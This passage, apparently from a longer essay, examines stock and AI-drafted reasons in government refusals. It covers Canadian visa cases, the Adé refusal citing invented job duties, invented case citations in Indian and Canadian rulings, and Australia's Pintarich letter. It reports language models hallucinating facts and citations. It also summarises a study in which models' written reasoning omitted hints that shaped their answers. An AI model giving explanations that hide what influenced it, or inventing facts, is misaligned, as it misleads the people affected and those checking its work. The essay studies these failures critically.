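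At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better argument. The duties in the employer's letter matched Safarian's current duties almost word for word, so perhaps the promotion was not real. The judge refused to consider this argument because it was not in the officer's notes and the letter could be read in two ways. As in *Chenery*, the government had to defend the decision on the reasons the officer had given.

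Khosravi's case came before the same judge a few days later. She had trained as an engineer, worked in oil and gas and taken an MBA. Then she became interested in tourism, began guiding tours part-time and eventually gave up engineering. She now wanted to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran, and explained in her study plan that she needed the one-year diploma to run it. The officer answered with three sentences that the judge recognised from many other refusals:

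- The course was at a lower level than her previous studies.
- It appeared redundant given her studies and employment.
- It was not reasonable given its cost.

In *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court checked each sentence against the plan. The first was true but did not count against her, because people who change careers often take a lower-level course in the new field. The second did not fit the evidence, because guiding tours is not the same as running a hotel. The third depended on the other two, since the cost was unreasonable only if the course was no use to her. The judge concluded that the officer had probably noted a few facts and generated the reasons by "ticking boxes", and had overlooked the hotel.

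The judge thought that one more sentence might have been enough. An officer who really did find the course redundant could have kept the standard wording and written something like this (the details of the course are invented):

> The proposed course appears redundant given the applicant's previous studies. She says she needs it to run a hotel, but seven of its ten units are in accounting, marketing and staff management, which her MBA already covered.

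That reason might still be wrong. Khosravi could reply that hotel accounting is a separate subject, and a judge could see what the officer had been thinking.

Fatemah Mehrara was a chemical engineer whose production business had stopped during the pandemic. She wanted to take a master's degree in management and then start again. The officer wrote more than the one in Khosravi's case but left two steps unexplained. The notes recorded that her ties to Iran were weaker because her son would travel with her, although her husband was staying behind. The officer also called it "unclear" why someone with a business to maintain would choose to study, although she had explained that the business had closed. Justice Battista set the refusal aside, quoting an earlier ruling that refusing a student because a child is coming too amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member.

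Five cases are too few to show how judges generally decide. The two groups also involved different permits. The two refusals that stood were for work permits, where a business plan gives an officer many concrete facts to question, and the three that were set aside were for study permits. But the contrast fits the test in *Safarian*. That test is limited because a judge can detect only inattention that leaves a mismatch. If Khosravi had been an accountant applying for a basic accounting course, the same three sentences might have been accepted, even with the officer ticking the same boxes just as quickly.

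### The deleted working notes

No judge in these five cases found that Chinook had caused an error. In *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond did not know whether it had, but warned that a tool which gives officers a "truncated vision" of an application may well lead to unreasonable decisions. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) concludes that a general objection to the software will fail, and that an applicant must connect the software to a specific error.

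Applicants have little evidence to make that connection, because each day the department deletes the material Chinook produces. IRCC says this protects privacy by avoiding a second database of personal information. The department had already raised the missing spreadsheets in an affidavit in *Ocran* (2022), but the judge left the point open, according to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers. Mehrara's lawyers pressed the point, arguing that the court could not review the decision properly without the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet.

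Justice Battista examined these separately. Working notes are reminders that officers write to themselves on a file, which the user manual compares to a "post-it note". The officer's final notes replace them, and the judge thought that review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every passing thought. Risk indicators warn of patterns that the department associates with fraud or other problems. The system had recorded none for Mehrara, and her officer testified to not knowing what they were. The spreadsheet mostly repeated information already in GCMS.

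The judge therefore held that the record was complete enough for this case, where the mismatch between the study plan and the reasons was plain without the deleted material. But the judge warned that this might not be true in other cases, particularly where an application carried risk indicators, so the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". The judge added that a duty to justify decisions would mean little without a basic understanding of how officials reach them.

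The warning matters most when the final reasons look sound. An officer might see a note that people from a certain employer tend to overstay, refuse on that basis, and then select a sentence about weak finances that happens to fit the file. The applicant could not show the real basis for the refusal, because the working notes would be gone by the next day. Sergio Karas calls this a "black box" problem, in which applicants have to prove the software's effect without the information they would need (Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, which also discusses lawyers' own use of AI). Keeping the notes for as long as an applicant may go to court would be a simple remedy, though it would mean storing more personal data.

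### The rise in court cases

Immigration lawyers say that stock refusals have become far more common. They point to the Federal Court's caseload, which Global News (2026) reported as follows:

| Year | New immigration cases |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 6,400 |
| 2021 | about 9,700 |
| 2025 | more than 28,000 |
| 2026, first three months | more than 6,600 |

Jacqueline Bonisteel, a lawyer in Ottawa, said that officers used to give a brief explanation that showed some engagement with the evidence, whereas refusals now consist of "canned lines". She blamed technology and the pressure on officers to work fast. Nalini Reddy, who practises in Winnipeg, said the department refused a woman a visitor visa because of her family ties in Canada. The woman's partner was Canadian, but her children, other relatives and friends were all in the Philippines.

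The department denied that technology had caused the increase. Taous Ait, a spokeswoman for the immigration minister, said that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review and that AI plays no part in the decision. She attributed the extra litigation partly to record numbers of decisions and to having more applicants than places.

The figures cannot settle the dispute, because the number of legal challenges depends on how many people the department refuses as well as on how well it explains the refusals. The figures also cover more than visa refusals. CTV News (2026) reported that the court had seen growth in cases about work, travel and study permits, but also in urgent motions to stop deportations and in applications to make the department decide, which are complaints about delay rather than boilerplate.

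The timing also fits poorly with the lawyers' explanation, because Chinook was introduced in 2018 but the 2020 caseload was in line with the previous decade's. The increase may still have followed wider use of the tool, but the court's totals do not show when each office adopted it.

A better clue is the share of cases in which a judge gives permission (leave) for a full hearing, which requires an arguable point. Moving2Canada (2026), a website for newcomers, found that this share was roughly 9 to 12 per cent in both 2020 and 2025. At those rates, arguable cases rose from about 600 or 700 a year to about 3,000, roughly in proportion to the total. If reasons had become much worse, one might expect a larger share to get leave. But the share is a crude measure, and the 2025 figure may still change, since a lawyer told CTV News that applicants now wait six to twelve months for a decision on leave.

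Court figures also leave out people who never sue. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper from a Canadian law firm, argues that the cost of a court challenge keeps many applicants from bringing one. A fairer test would be to have independent reviewers compare the officers' notes with the files for a random sample of each year's refusals, including those that nobody challenged.

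### A template that reversed the logic

The Canadian sentences were at least intelligible. An American court met one that the government's own lawyer could not explain.

Christine Bjornson had constant severe headaches after what appeared to be nine operations on her brain and spine, and she applied for federal disability benefits. A doctor hired by a state agency reported that in an eight-hour day she could sit for 90 minutes, stand for 60 and walk for 30, and would have to lie down for the rest. An expert on jobs testified that nobody would employ her if she had to lie down at irregular times for even an hour a day. Her claim therefore depended largely on whether the administrative law judge, the official who hears such claims, believed her account of the pain.

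The judge did not. The decision included a paragraph that the Social Security Administration, which runs the programme, had drafted for use in any suitable case. It described her statements about her symptoms as "not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with the above" assessment of her ability to work. Judge Richard Posner took this apart in the Seventh Circuit's *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), a ruling of the federal appeal court in Chicago. The assessment was not "above" at all, since it came later in the decision. Worse, the paragraph made the reasoning circular:

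1. Bjornson can do a desk job because she is exaggerating her pain.
2. She is exaggerating her pain because she can do a desk job.

The judge was allowed to take only the first step, and only with evidence that the claimant was exaggerating. The template used the second step instead. Judge Posner wrote that this "gets things backwards". When the appeal judges asked the government's lawyer what the paragraph meant, he admitted that he did not know.

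The government called the template an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but its history shows how central drafting can go wrong. An earlier version found claimants "not entirely credible". In 2010 the same court dismissed that wording as "meaningless boilerplate" because it gave no indication of how much of the testimony the judge had believed. The version in Bjornson's case added an explanation, but it was circular.

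She won partly because of the template and partly because Judge Posner found the administrative law judge's pages of specific reasoning full of mistakes. For example, the reasoning treated her need to lie down as if sitting in a chair would meet it, and suggested that the state's doctor was sympathetic to her as a patient, although she was a stranger to him when he examined her. Later rulings confirm that the paragraph does not by itself invalidate a decision. In a 2018 case reported by The Indiana Lawyer, the same court described similar language as meaningless if the judge offers no further explanation. The Canadian position is similar.

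### A portal with no room for the facts

In India, notices proposing to cancel a business's registration for the goods and services tax sometimes contained only a standard sentence. A registered business can charge the tax to its customers and reclaim the tax it pays on its own purchases, but it can do neither if officials cancel its registration. Before cancelling, they must send a notice asking the business to show why they should not.

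A dyeing and printing firm in Ahmedabad received a templated notice through the tax portal in September 2018. The reason given was one line, copied from the rules, about taxpayers who had not filed returns for six months in a row. The firm did not reply, and twelve days after the notice an official cancelled its registration retroactively from the day it began. Another business received a single line alleging fraud, misstatement or suppression of facts. A third asked for more time and received an order without reasons.

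Some of these lines were worse than others. A firm can usually find out whether it has filed its returns, even if the notice does not name the missing months. But a business accused of fraud in one line cannot tell which of its statements officials think are false, so it has no specific claim to answer.

In *Aggarwal Dyeing and Printing Works Vs State of Gujarat* (2022), the Gujarat High Court asked why officials kept sending notices like these. The state's lawyer blamed technical faults in the portal that made it hard to upload detailed notices and orders. The court called this explanation "baffling". Quoting India's Supreme Court, it held that "rubber-stamp reasons" are no substitute for a real decision-making process. It cancelled the notices and orders without deciding who owed what, and left officials free to start again with proper details. It told them to issue notices and orders on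 paper until the portal was repaired, with the facts and reasons, and to send them by registered post.

The remedy rightly makes an agency whose form is too small for its reasons find another way to give them. But the problem continued. In a later Gujarat High Court case, *Shree Ram Construction vs. State Of Gujarat*, the state's lawyer did not dispute that the portal had generated both the notice and the order automatically. Three years after issuing its guidelines, the court applied them to another cancellation without reasons (Tax Management India, 2025).

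### The case for standard wording

Agencies have good reasons to use stock sentences, including consistency. If two people fail for the same reason, they should be able to see that, and an agency that uses one sentence per ground can count how often its officers rely on each. But identical wording does not guarantee identical treatment. Khosravi and a student with no plan might both read that their course "appears redundant", though only the student with no plan would have been fairly assessed.

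Standard wording can also be better than what an officer would write unaided. A lawyer can check a paragraph that sets out the legal test or the deadline for an appeal, whereas an officer who paraphrases it may get it wrong. This defence is strong for the parts of a notice that are the same for everyone, but weaker for the reason itself, because testing a sentence shows only that it states a possible ground correctly. Whether the ground applies is a new question in each case, which is why *Safarian* does not protect wording just because a court has approved it before.

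The strongest argument for standard wording is speed. Canadian judges accept that visa officers face a large volume of applications and do not need to write long reasons. When a decision applies a fixed rule, a stock sentence with the right details filled in may be enough. The Ahmedabad notice would have been adequate with the missing months filled in.

When a decision requires judgement, standard wording saves less time than it seems to. An officer who had read Khosravi's plan could type the extra sentence Justice Grammond wanted in perhaps a minute. An officer who had not read it would need much longer, but had to read it anyway. A quick refusal may also be challenged in court. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in Ontario, told Global News about a client, an Afghan refugee, who won a court challenge because an officer had overlooked evidence. The reasons in the second decision were copied and pasted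 from the first, including the mistake. The client sued again, and after more than a year and a half the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

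## Refusal letters drafted by generative AI

When an officer pastes old reasons into a new refusal, as happened to Koltun's client, anyone can detect the copying by comparing the two letters. Generative AI is software, usually a large language model, that writes new text on request. It can word every refusal differently, so comparing letters does not reveal its use.

When a template prints a wrong figure, a technician can trace it to one field in a database. A language model works from an instruction, which may include the outcome, and some or all of the case file, such as the application form, an employer's letter and bank statements. It writes the letter a word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. Most systems add some randomness to the choice, so the same request can produce different letters. Models usually stay close to the documents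 they receive, but their sentences are not linked to individual database fields. When a model invents a fact, which researchers call hallucination, the false sentence is as fluent as the true ones.

The invented heating grant shows how much the outcome can shape the text. Suppose the officer enters "refuse, income too high", and a model with the woman's file writes the rest:

> Your pension is £1,390 a month. You also receive regular support of £750 from M. Keller, which brings your household's income to £2,140. This is above the limit of £1,900.

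Had the officer entered "approve", the model might have written this:

> Your pension of £1,390 a month is within the limit of £1,900. We did not count the £750 that M. Keller paid you in March, because a single payment is not regular income.

Every figure in both letters comes from the file. But the refusal depends on the word "regular", which the model added because a refusal required it. The officer may never have considered whether that word applied.

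Generated prose also weakens the best evidence that courts have had of an officer's attention. The court upheld Haghshenas's refusal because the officer's notes discussed details of his business plan, such as the missing warehouse. A model that has the plan can mention the warehouse too, so such details then prove only that the software had the file. A stock phrase like "Eligibility requirements not met" at least doesn't mislead in this way, since any reader can tell how little it explains.

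### The refusal of Kémy Adé

Kémy Adé, a health scientist from France with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence in Canada. About a year later, in late February 2026, IRCC refused her because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. The letter gave those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, reports that Adé had never done any of this or mentioned it in her application.

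The Toronto Star first reported the case on 24 March. The letter ended with a disclaimer that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. The disclaimer added that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a passage of the Star's report quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal.

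Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend "how any human being could make this decision". Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Star's interviews, though its headline gets Adé's nationality wrong. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the process. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The press reports from March and April do not mention a new decision.

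IRCC's reply does not explain where the robot panels came from. A model may have invented the duties while summarising Adé's documents, and the officer may have refused her after comparing the summary with the occupation she had claimed. In that case a person made the decision without a recommendation from the software, but the only stated reason came from the software. Or the officer may have had some other reason, and a model made up the duties while drafting the letter, so Adé never learned the real reason. The duties could also have come from another applicant's papers in her file, since the list reads like a genuine job description for someone who builds industrial controls. The model might then have accurately summarised the wrong document.

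The instruction given to the model, the documents it received and its output would show which of these happened. Vukelic told the Star he would love to see what the officer saw. Under all three explanations, the verification failed, because a glance at Adé's job title should have raised a doubt about robot panels.

In one respect, the generated text served Adé better than boilerplate would have. Because the letter was specific, she could see at once that it was wrong. If the officer had used a stock sentence saying that her duties did not match, she might have sent more evidence about her research and never guessed the problem. An invented claim closer to the truth would be harder to dispute. If the letter had said that she spent most of her week teaching, the department could have treated her objection as a disagreement about emphasis, and a judge might have deferred to the officer.

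Powell advises applicants to compare every duty in the refusal with their application and to act quickly, because the time limits for judicial review are short. This is better protection than Powell's other suggestion, to describe their duties so precisely that no reader, human or automated, can misinterpret them. The latter is sensible, but it probably would not have helped here, because no reasonable reader would find control circuits in an immunologist's duties.

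### What the department says about generative AI

IRCC had been telling Parliament and the public that it did not use generative AI in decisions. In a November 2024 answer published by openparliament.ca, it said it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications. It added that it had drafted internal guidance on using generative AI in application processing.

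IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, is dated 12 February, about two weeks before Adé's refusal. It states that the department does not allow generative AI tools to support decision-making on applications. A few lines later it lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. It also announces an internal chatbot, IRCC Assistant, which helps employees with writing, editing, summarising and analysis.

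The department published its first AI strategy the same month (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* explains how these statements can be consistent. It classes "creating summaries" and "producing documents" as everyday administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process", and rates their risk as low.

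That rating suits a summary of a policy paper before a meeting, but not a summary of an employer's letter in a case that depends on the applicant's duties, because an officer who relies on that summary is deciding on its version of the facts. The category is based on the task, even though the risk depends on what the officer does with the result. In *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*, the department confirmed to Alota that it uses AI and advanced analytics for "generating officer summaries", although the statement does not specify generative AI.

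Classifying a tool as administrative can also exempt it from assessment. Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about risks, for tools that make or recommend decisions. Other tools are exempt, according to *Uses of technology across the department*, IRCC's public list of processing tools. The list covers visa triage and the spreadsheet that saves officers time, but no generative AI tool, so an applicant who read it would have had no warning that one might be used.

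In its strategy, the department makes two promises that address Adé's problem. It promises to identify AI output as such, and to have all AI-generated information that supports its administrative processes "rigorously validated against reliable sources". The disclaimer in Adé's letter partly fulfilled the first promise. Keeping the second required someone to compare the generated duties with her employment documents. Without the disclaimer, Vukelic might have assumed the mistake was clerical and not asked about software, so the department should not be discouraged from making such disclosures.

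Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that, after the Star's report, the department repeated that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application. Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration told Jagannathan that if the wording fails the standard in *Vavilov*, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine produced it. This is right when the reasons are inadequate, since a court can set aside a refusal worded "not consistent with a temporary stay" without asking who wrote it. The origin matters more when the reasons look good, because their only fault may then be that they were not any official's actual reasons.

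Since 26 May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal, most people refused permanent residence also receive a note "written by the officer who made the final decision", according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*. If officers write these notes themselves, an applicant can compare the note with the letter and spot a reason that appears in only one. But if the IRCC Assistant drafts both from the same faulty summary, the error will appear in both and look better supported than it would in the letter alone.

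### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, piloted a language model that summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officers deciding the claims. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool saved the officers an average of 23 minutes a case. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot.

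The 9 per cent includes summaries that may have been accurate but gave the officer no way to find the relevant passage, so it is not a rate of invented facts. Missing references still matter because without them officers cannot check a claim quickly. The 23 minutes saved are a real gain for officers with a backlog. In 100 cases, the 91 usable summaries would save nearly 35 hours, or almost four hours for each defective summary.

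Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on who finds the faulty summaries. The Home Office removed them before they could do harm, but in daily use the officer would have to notice them. The reliable way to notice an omission is to read the transcript, which uses up the time the tool saved. A summary that leaves out the date of an arrest may look complete. If the claimant later gives the date, an officer who knows only the summary may think the claimant has added it to improve the story. This would appear in the refusal letter as a finding about the claimant's honesty, with no sign that it came from relying on a summary. An agency cannot assume that a professional will catch such mistakes, since doctors in experiments have let through AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors.

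### Authorities that do not exist

Invented court rulings, the best-known errors of language models, have begun to appear in official decisions. In the Bombay High Court's *KMG Wires Private Limited v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), a company that had declared an income of about 31 million rupees was assessed at about 279 million. The centre assesses returns electronically, without taxpayers and officers meeting. Most of the increase came from loans the directors had made to the company, and the officer justified that part by citing three judicial decisions that did not exist.

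The court set the assessment aside and told the tax authorities to start again with a proper notice and a hearing. The judges warned officials with quasi-judicial powers not to rely blindly on AI output and to verify it before use. They assumed that AI was the source, which the three non-existent cases make likely.

The officer also made a mistake that a search of a legal database would not reveal. The assessment disallowed purchases from a supplier on the ground that the supplier had not answered an official inquiry, when it had sent a detailed reply. This error can be explained without AI, and it suggests that the invented cases were part of a wider failure to look at the file.

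A Canadian ruling shows why a false citation does not by itself prove that software wrote the decision. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, part of the tribunal that decides refugee claims, took away a man's refugee status after the government learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had known nothing of the case and that his former employer, a Hungarian police force, had invented it in retaliation. People who commit a "serious non-political crime" abroad before they are admitted as refugees cannot have refugee status, so the division had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was.

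*Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Angus Grant sent *Horvath v. Canada* back on 3 November 2026 because the division had answered the central question in the case by quoting what appeared to be a "phantom" Federal Court decision. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real ruling, or an accurate paraphrase without a citation. He found it "completely unclear" how the citation had come into existence.

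Nobody has established that AI was involved. The question did not come up in the proceedings, and the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that he does not believe it was. He thinks the division was careless and misunderstood the large bundle of case law that the government had given it. His view deserves weight because he had every reason to blame software if he suspected it. The tribunal said that it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions, though that does not show what happened in 2024.

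The IRB's *Practice notice* requires a party who uses AI to write or materially change a document to declare it and to name the person who verified any cited case law. The tribunal does not ask the same of its members, who are banned from using AI. Even with that ban, naming a person who had confirmed the citations would have been as useful in *Horvath* as in a lawyer's brief, because the issue there was whether someone had checked the authority.

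False citations are also the easiest errors to catch in generated letters. A clerk can search for a case name in a minute without knowing anything about the applicant, and a program could do it for every letter before posting. Checking Adé's duties, by contrast, required her file, and checking the word "regular" in the heating letter requires both the file and an understanding of rule 6. An agency that responds to these scandals only by checking citations will prevent the most embarrassing errors but miss those that are hardest for recipients to prove.

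### Reasons written after the outcome

A letter whose facts and citations are all correct may still misstate why the agency decided as it did. If an officer chooses "refuse" and then asks a model for the reasons, the model selects material in the file that supports a refusal. The letter may omit what actually led the officer to refuse, such as a hunch, a risk flag or a daily target.

The rule in *Chenery* excludes reasons first offered after the decision, but a model can put the stronger argument a lawyer might otherwise make later into the refusal letter before it is sent. A court will usually treat that argument as the agency's own ground. To show otherwise, the recipient would need the officer's instruction to the model and a record of when each text was written.

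Timestamps alone can mislead about whether software drafted the reasons for a refusal. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about refusal reasons with exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and questioned whether anyone had reviewed the file in substance. The match may be a sign of automatic drafting, but Chinook could also give a decision and its reasons the same timestamp when it copies them into the case system, even if an officer had spent hours on them. A useful record would show when the officer opened the documents and chose the outcome, and when the first draft of the reasons appeared.

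Letting the model propose the outcome as well may not solve the problem, because research on language models gives reason to doubt that it would explain its own proposal accurately. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they could infer that the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

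In a study by Anthropic, models that used a hint to reach an answer usually did not mention it in their explanations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The explanations that left the hint out were also longer on average than those that mentioned it. A judge might well take length and detail in a refusal letter as signs of care.

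The experiment used exam questions, and newer models have replaced both of those it tested, so its percentages do not carry over to any agency's software. It does show that a model can give a detailed, sensible explanation that omits what changed its answer. A model drafting a visa refusal could likewise omit the influence of the applicant's nationality or the visa office that handled the file. Asking the model afterwards why it proposed a refusal would only produce another explanation of the same kind. A better test, which follows the experiment's method, is to change one fact in the file, run the case again and see whether the outcome changes. If the woman's heating grant is still refused after M. Keller's £750 is removed from the file, the letter is wrong to give the £750 as the reason.

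A defender of generated reasons can reply that officers have always decided first and then looked for respectable grounds, and that no court can inspect their thoughts either. The officer in Khosravi's case may have decided before choosing the three stock sentences. On this view, a model only writes up the officer's conclusion more clearly, and a clear letter gives the recipient more to argue with.

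The comparison is partly fair, and generated text may well be better for recipients than the boilerplate it replaces. But an officer who has to write the reasons personally may struggle to justify the word "regular" and change the decision, while a model that has already been told to refuse can still produce the reasons.

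## Signed letters with no decision by the signatory

Most official letters end with somebody's name, and recipients assume that this person decided the case. If the refusal of the heating grant ends with "J. Marsh, Head of Grants", the name shows that the letter comes from the authority and that Marsh takes responsibility for it. But Marsh may never have opened the applicant's file or seen the letter, because the software may add the same name to every refusal. Courts seldom have to decide what such a name proves, though an Australian court did in 2018, in a case about a letter that nobody had read before it was sent.

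### Joseph Pintarich's payout figure

Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) billed him for about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in general interest charge, which the law adds to overdue tax. The ATO can cancel this interest, for example where special circumstances make that fair. Pintarich's accountant asked it to cancel all the interest, explaining that a long divorce had delayed the returns.

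Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, handled the request. He and Pintarich discussed a lump-sum payment by telephone but had different understandings of what it would settle. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

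Celantano keyed the payment details into a system that produces letters from bulk templates. In the letter of 8 December, the ATO agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The amounts compare as follows:

| | A$ |
|---|---|
| Tax and interest on the November bill | 1,156,787.72 |
| Tax that Celantano meant to collect first | 821,762.75 |
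| Interest included in the letter's figure | 17,352.68 |
| Payout figure in the letter | 839,115.43 |
| Difference between the bill and the payout figure | 317,672.29 |

The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich money, and he paid on the due date. In May 2015 the ATO refused his request to cancel the interest and demanded A$344,604.90. It later told him that it had issued the December letter "in error", and in 2016 it cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the ATO had already cancelled the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

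Pintarich lost and appealed to the Federal Court of Australia. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, three judges, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), had to work out how the letter came about. Celantano testified that he had not read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. He had never decided to cancel the interest, and he wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel more than A$75,000. The Deputy Commissioner whose printed name was on the letter had not considered the request either.

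### Two requirements for a decision

Kerr and colleagues agreed on how the letter read. Its natural meaning was that the payment would settle both the tax and the interest on the November bill. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that this did not show that anyone had decided to cancel the interest. A decision needed both of these:

- a mental process of reaching a conclusion
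- an outward expression of that conclusion

The letter expressed a decision to cancel the interest, but Celantano had not reached that decision. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, which the majority treated as a separate matter. The power to cancel the interest had therefore not been used, and the ATO could still refuse to cancel it.

The majority took the test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the office staff. The applicant's adviser sent in more arguments later that day. No one disputed that the member had reached a conclusion, only whether handing over the paper had made it final. In Pintarich's case, the majority relied on the other half of the test, the requirement that the decision-maker reach a conclusion.

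The majority accepted that people might think the result unfair, and that it left taxpayers unsure whether they could rely on official letters. But it said that the facts were unusual, that an agency would normally need evidence to disown a letter, and that this letter did not mention the request to cancel the interest. The law also lets the ATO cancel interest only if it is satisfied that particular grounds exist, and nobody had considered them. If the letter had been binding, the ATO would have given up almost A$318,000 of public money because of a stock sentence.

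Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to cancel the interest and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Justice Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it unread. In his view, such a letter would still bind the agency, just as a court order that misstates what the judge intended is binding until someone corrects it. The recipient of a tax demand from a dog catcher, however, could ignore it because a dog catcher has no authority to issue one.

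He also found it artificial for the ATO to stand by the letter's payment date but not its payout figure. He warned that the idea of a decision as a human thought followed by an outward act might soon be an "artefact of the past", because computers already decided many cases.

The dissent also described another defence, in which the ATO would have argued that the letter contained a decision but that a legal error was so serious it made the decision void. The ATO would then have had to prove the error. By arguing instead that there had been no decision, it needed only to prove what its officer had been thinking, and it could do that with the officer's own testimony.

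The ATO's position has some support, because between the letter and the payment date it sent Pintarich three statements showing a growing balance, which a careful accountant might have queried. But the letter offered a settlement conditional on payment, so a balance that remained until he paid was not obviously inconsistent with it.

The ruling does not settle whether someone in Pintarich's position could hold an agency to its letter on other legal grounds. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter had formed a contract, or that the ATO was estopped, meaning legally barred from going back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but all three judges held that it was too late, because the ATO might have brought different evidence if he had raised these arguments at the trial. Justice Kerr thought the arguments had potential merit.

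### An agency that can disown its letters

In principle, the majority's test can help recipients as well as agencies. If software sends a refusal that no officer has considered, the recipient can argue that the agency has not yet decided and ask a court to make it decide. *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, a commentary by the law firm Sladen Legal, warned that taxpayers might dispute even a clear decision on the ground that the officer had overlooked relevant material.

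In practice the test favours the agency, which knows who handled the file and can call that officer as a witness. The woman who was refused the heating grant does not know whether anybody read her application, so she has no reason to suspect that the authority never made a decision.

The majority allowed for exceptions. It accepted a Western Australian ruling about two organisers who had each applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The ruling held that when the local council gave one a permit, it also decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had considered that application.

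Parliament can also make the question irrelevant by letting a computer decide in an official's place. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count of 29 such provisions, covering 11 federal agencies. The majority's test therefore matters most where a law gives a person the power to decide but software produces the letter.

Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 because it found that the appeal had too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Soon afterwards a senior tax official agreed before a Senate committee that sending the letter in error had not been "a good look".

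The ATO used the same template 82,217 times in the 12 months to October 2018, according to its formal response, which the trade site Accountants Daily reported. If the wording misled only one recipient in a thousand, that would be about 80 people a year, which casts some doubt on the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare. The ATO also explained that the system had not let Celantano view the letter, change its text or alter the interest calculation before it went out. Justice Kerr's comparison with an unread dictated letter is therefore a little unfair to Celantano. But the ATO had chosen the system, which strengthens the case for holding it to what the letter said.

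The ATO replaced the unclear wording and promised to review all its payment-plan letters. It accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them, but maintained that nobody can tell from a document's wording alone whether it records a decision. Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the ATO has decided, when the ATO should tell them.

### The same power in 2026

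Eight years later, the ATO's letters about this interest had almost the opposite fault. The Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026), a review by the official who investigates complaints about the ATO, found officers relying heavily on standard paragraphs. The pasted text led some taxpayers to suspect, wrongly, that AI had written their letters. In the 20 cases the reviewers checked, some officers had analysed the request in detail in their internal notes but included little of that analysis in the letters. Some staff were reluctant to change a template because they regarded its wording as approved.

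The letter to Pintarich announced a decision that nobody had made. Officers did consider the cases behind these letters, but the letters do not show it, so a recipient cannot distinguish them from letters sent without any thought. One business director had described a stroke, heart surgery and continuing rehabilitation. The ATO cancelled the interest for one year, and neither the letter nor the internal notes explained why it had chosen that year.

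The ATO is also more generous than the court required. When it cancels interest by mistake, it generally does not reverse the decision. It will now reconsider a refusal if the taxpayer can point to an error, although its letters did not clearly mention this when the Tax Ombudsman reported. The only formal way to challenge a refusal is still to go to court, which few people in debt can afford. The ATO has agreed to review its recent changes within 12 months of completing them, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *Summary of implementation status at 30 April 2026* (2026).

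Another scandal, Robodebt, created pressure for wider reform. The Australian government had unlawfully used automated income calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the federal government began consulting on one in November 2024.

### Humanities grants and a borrowed name

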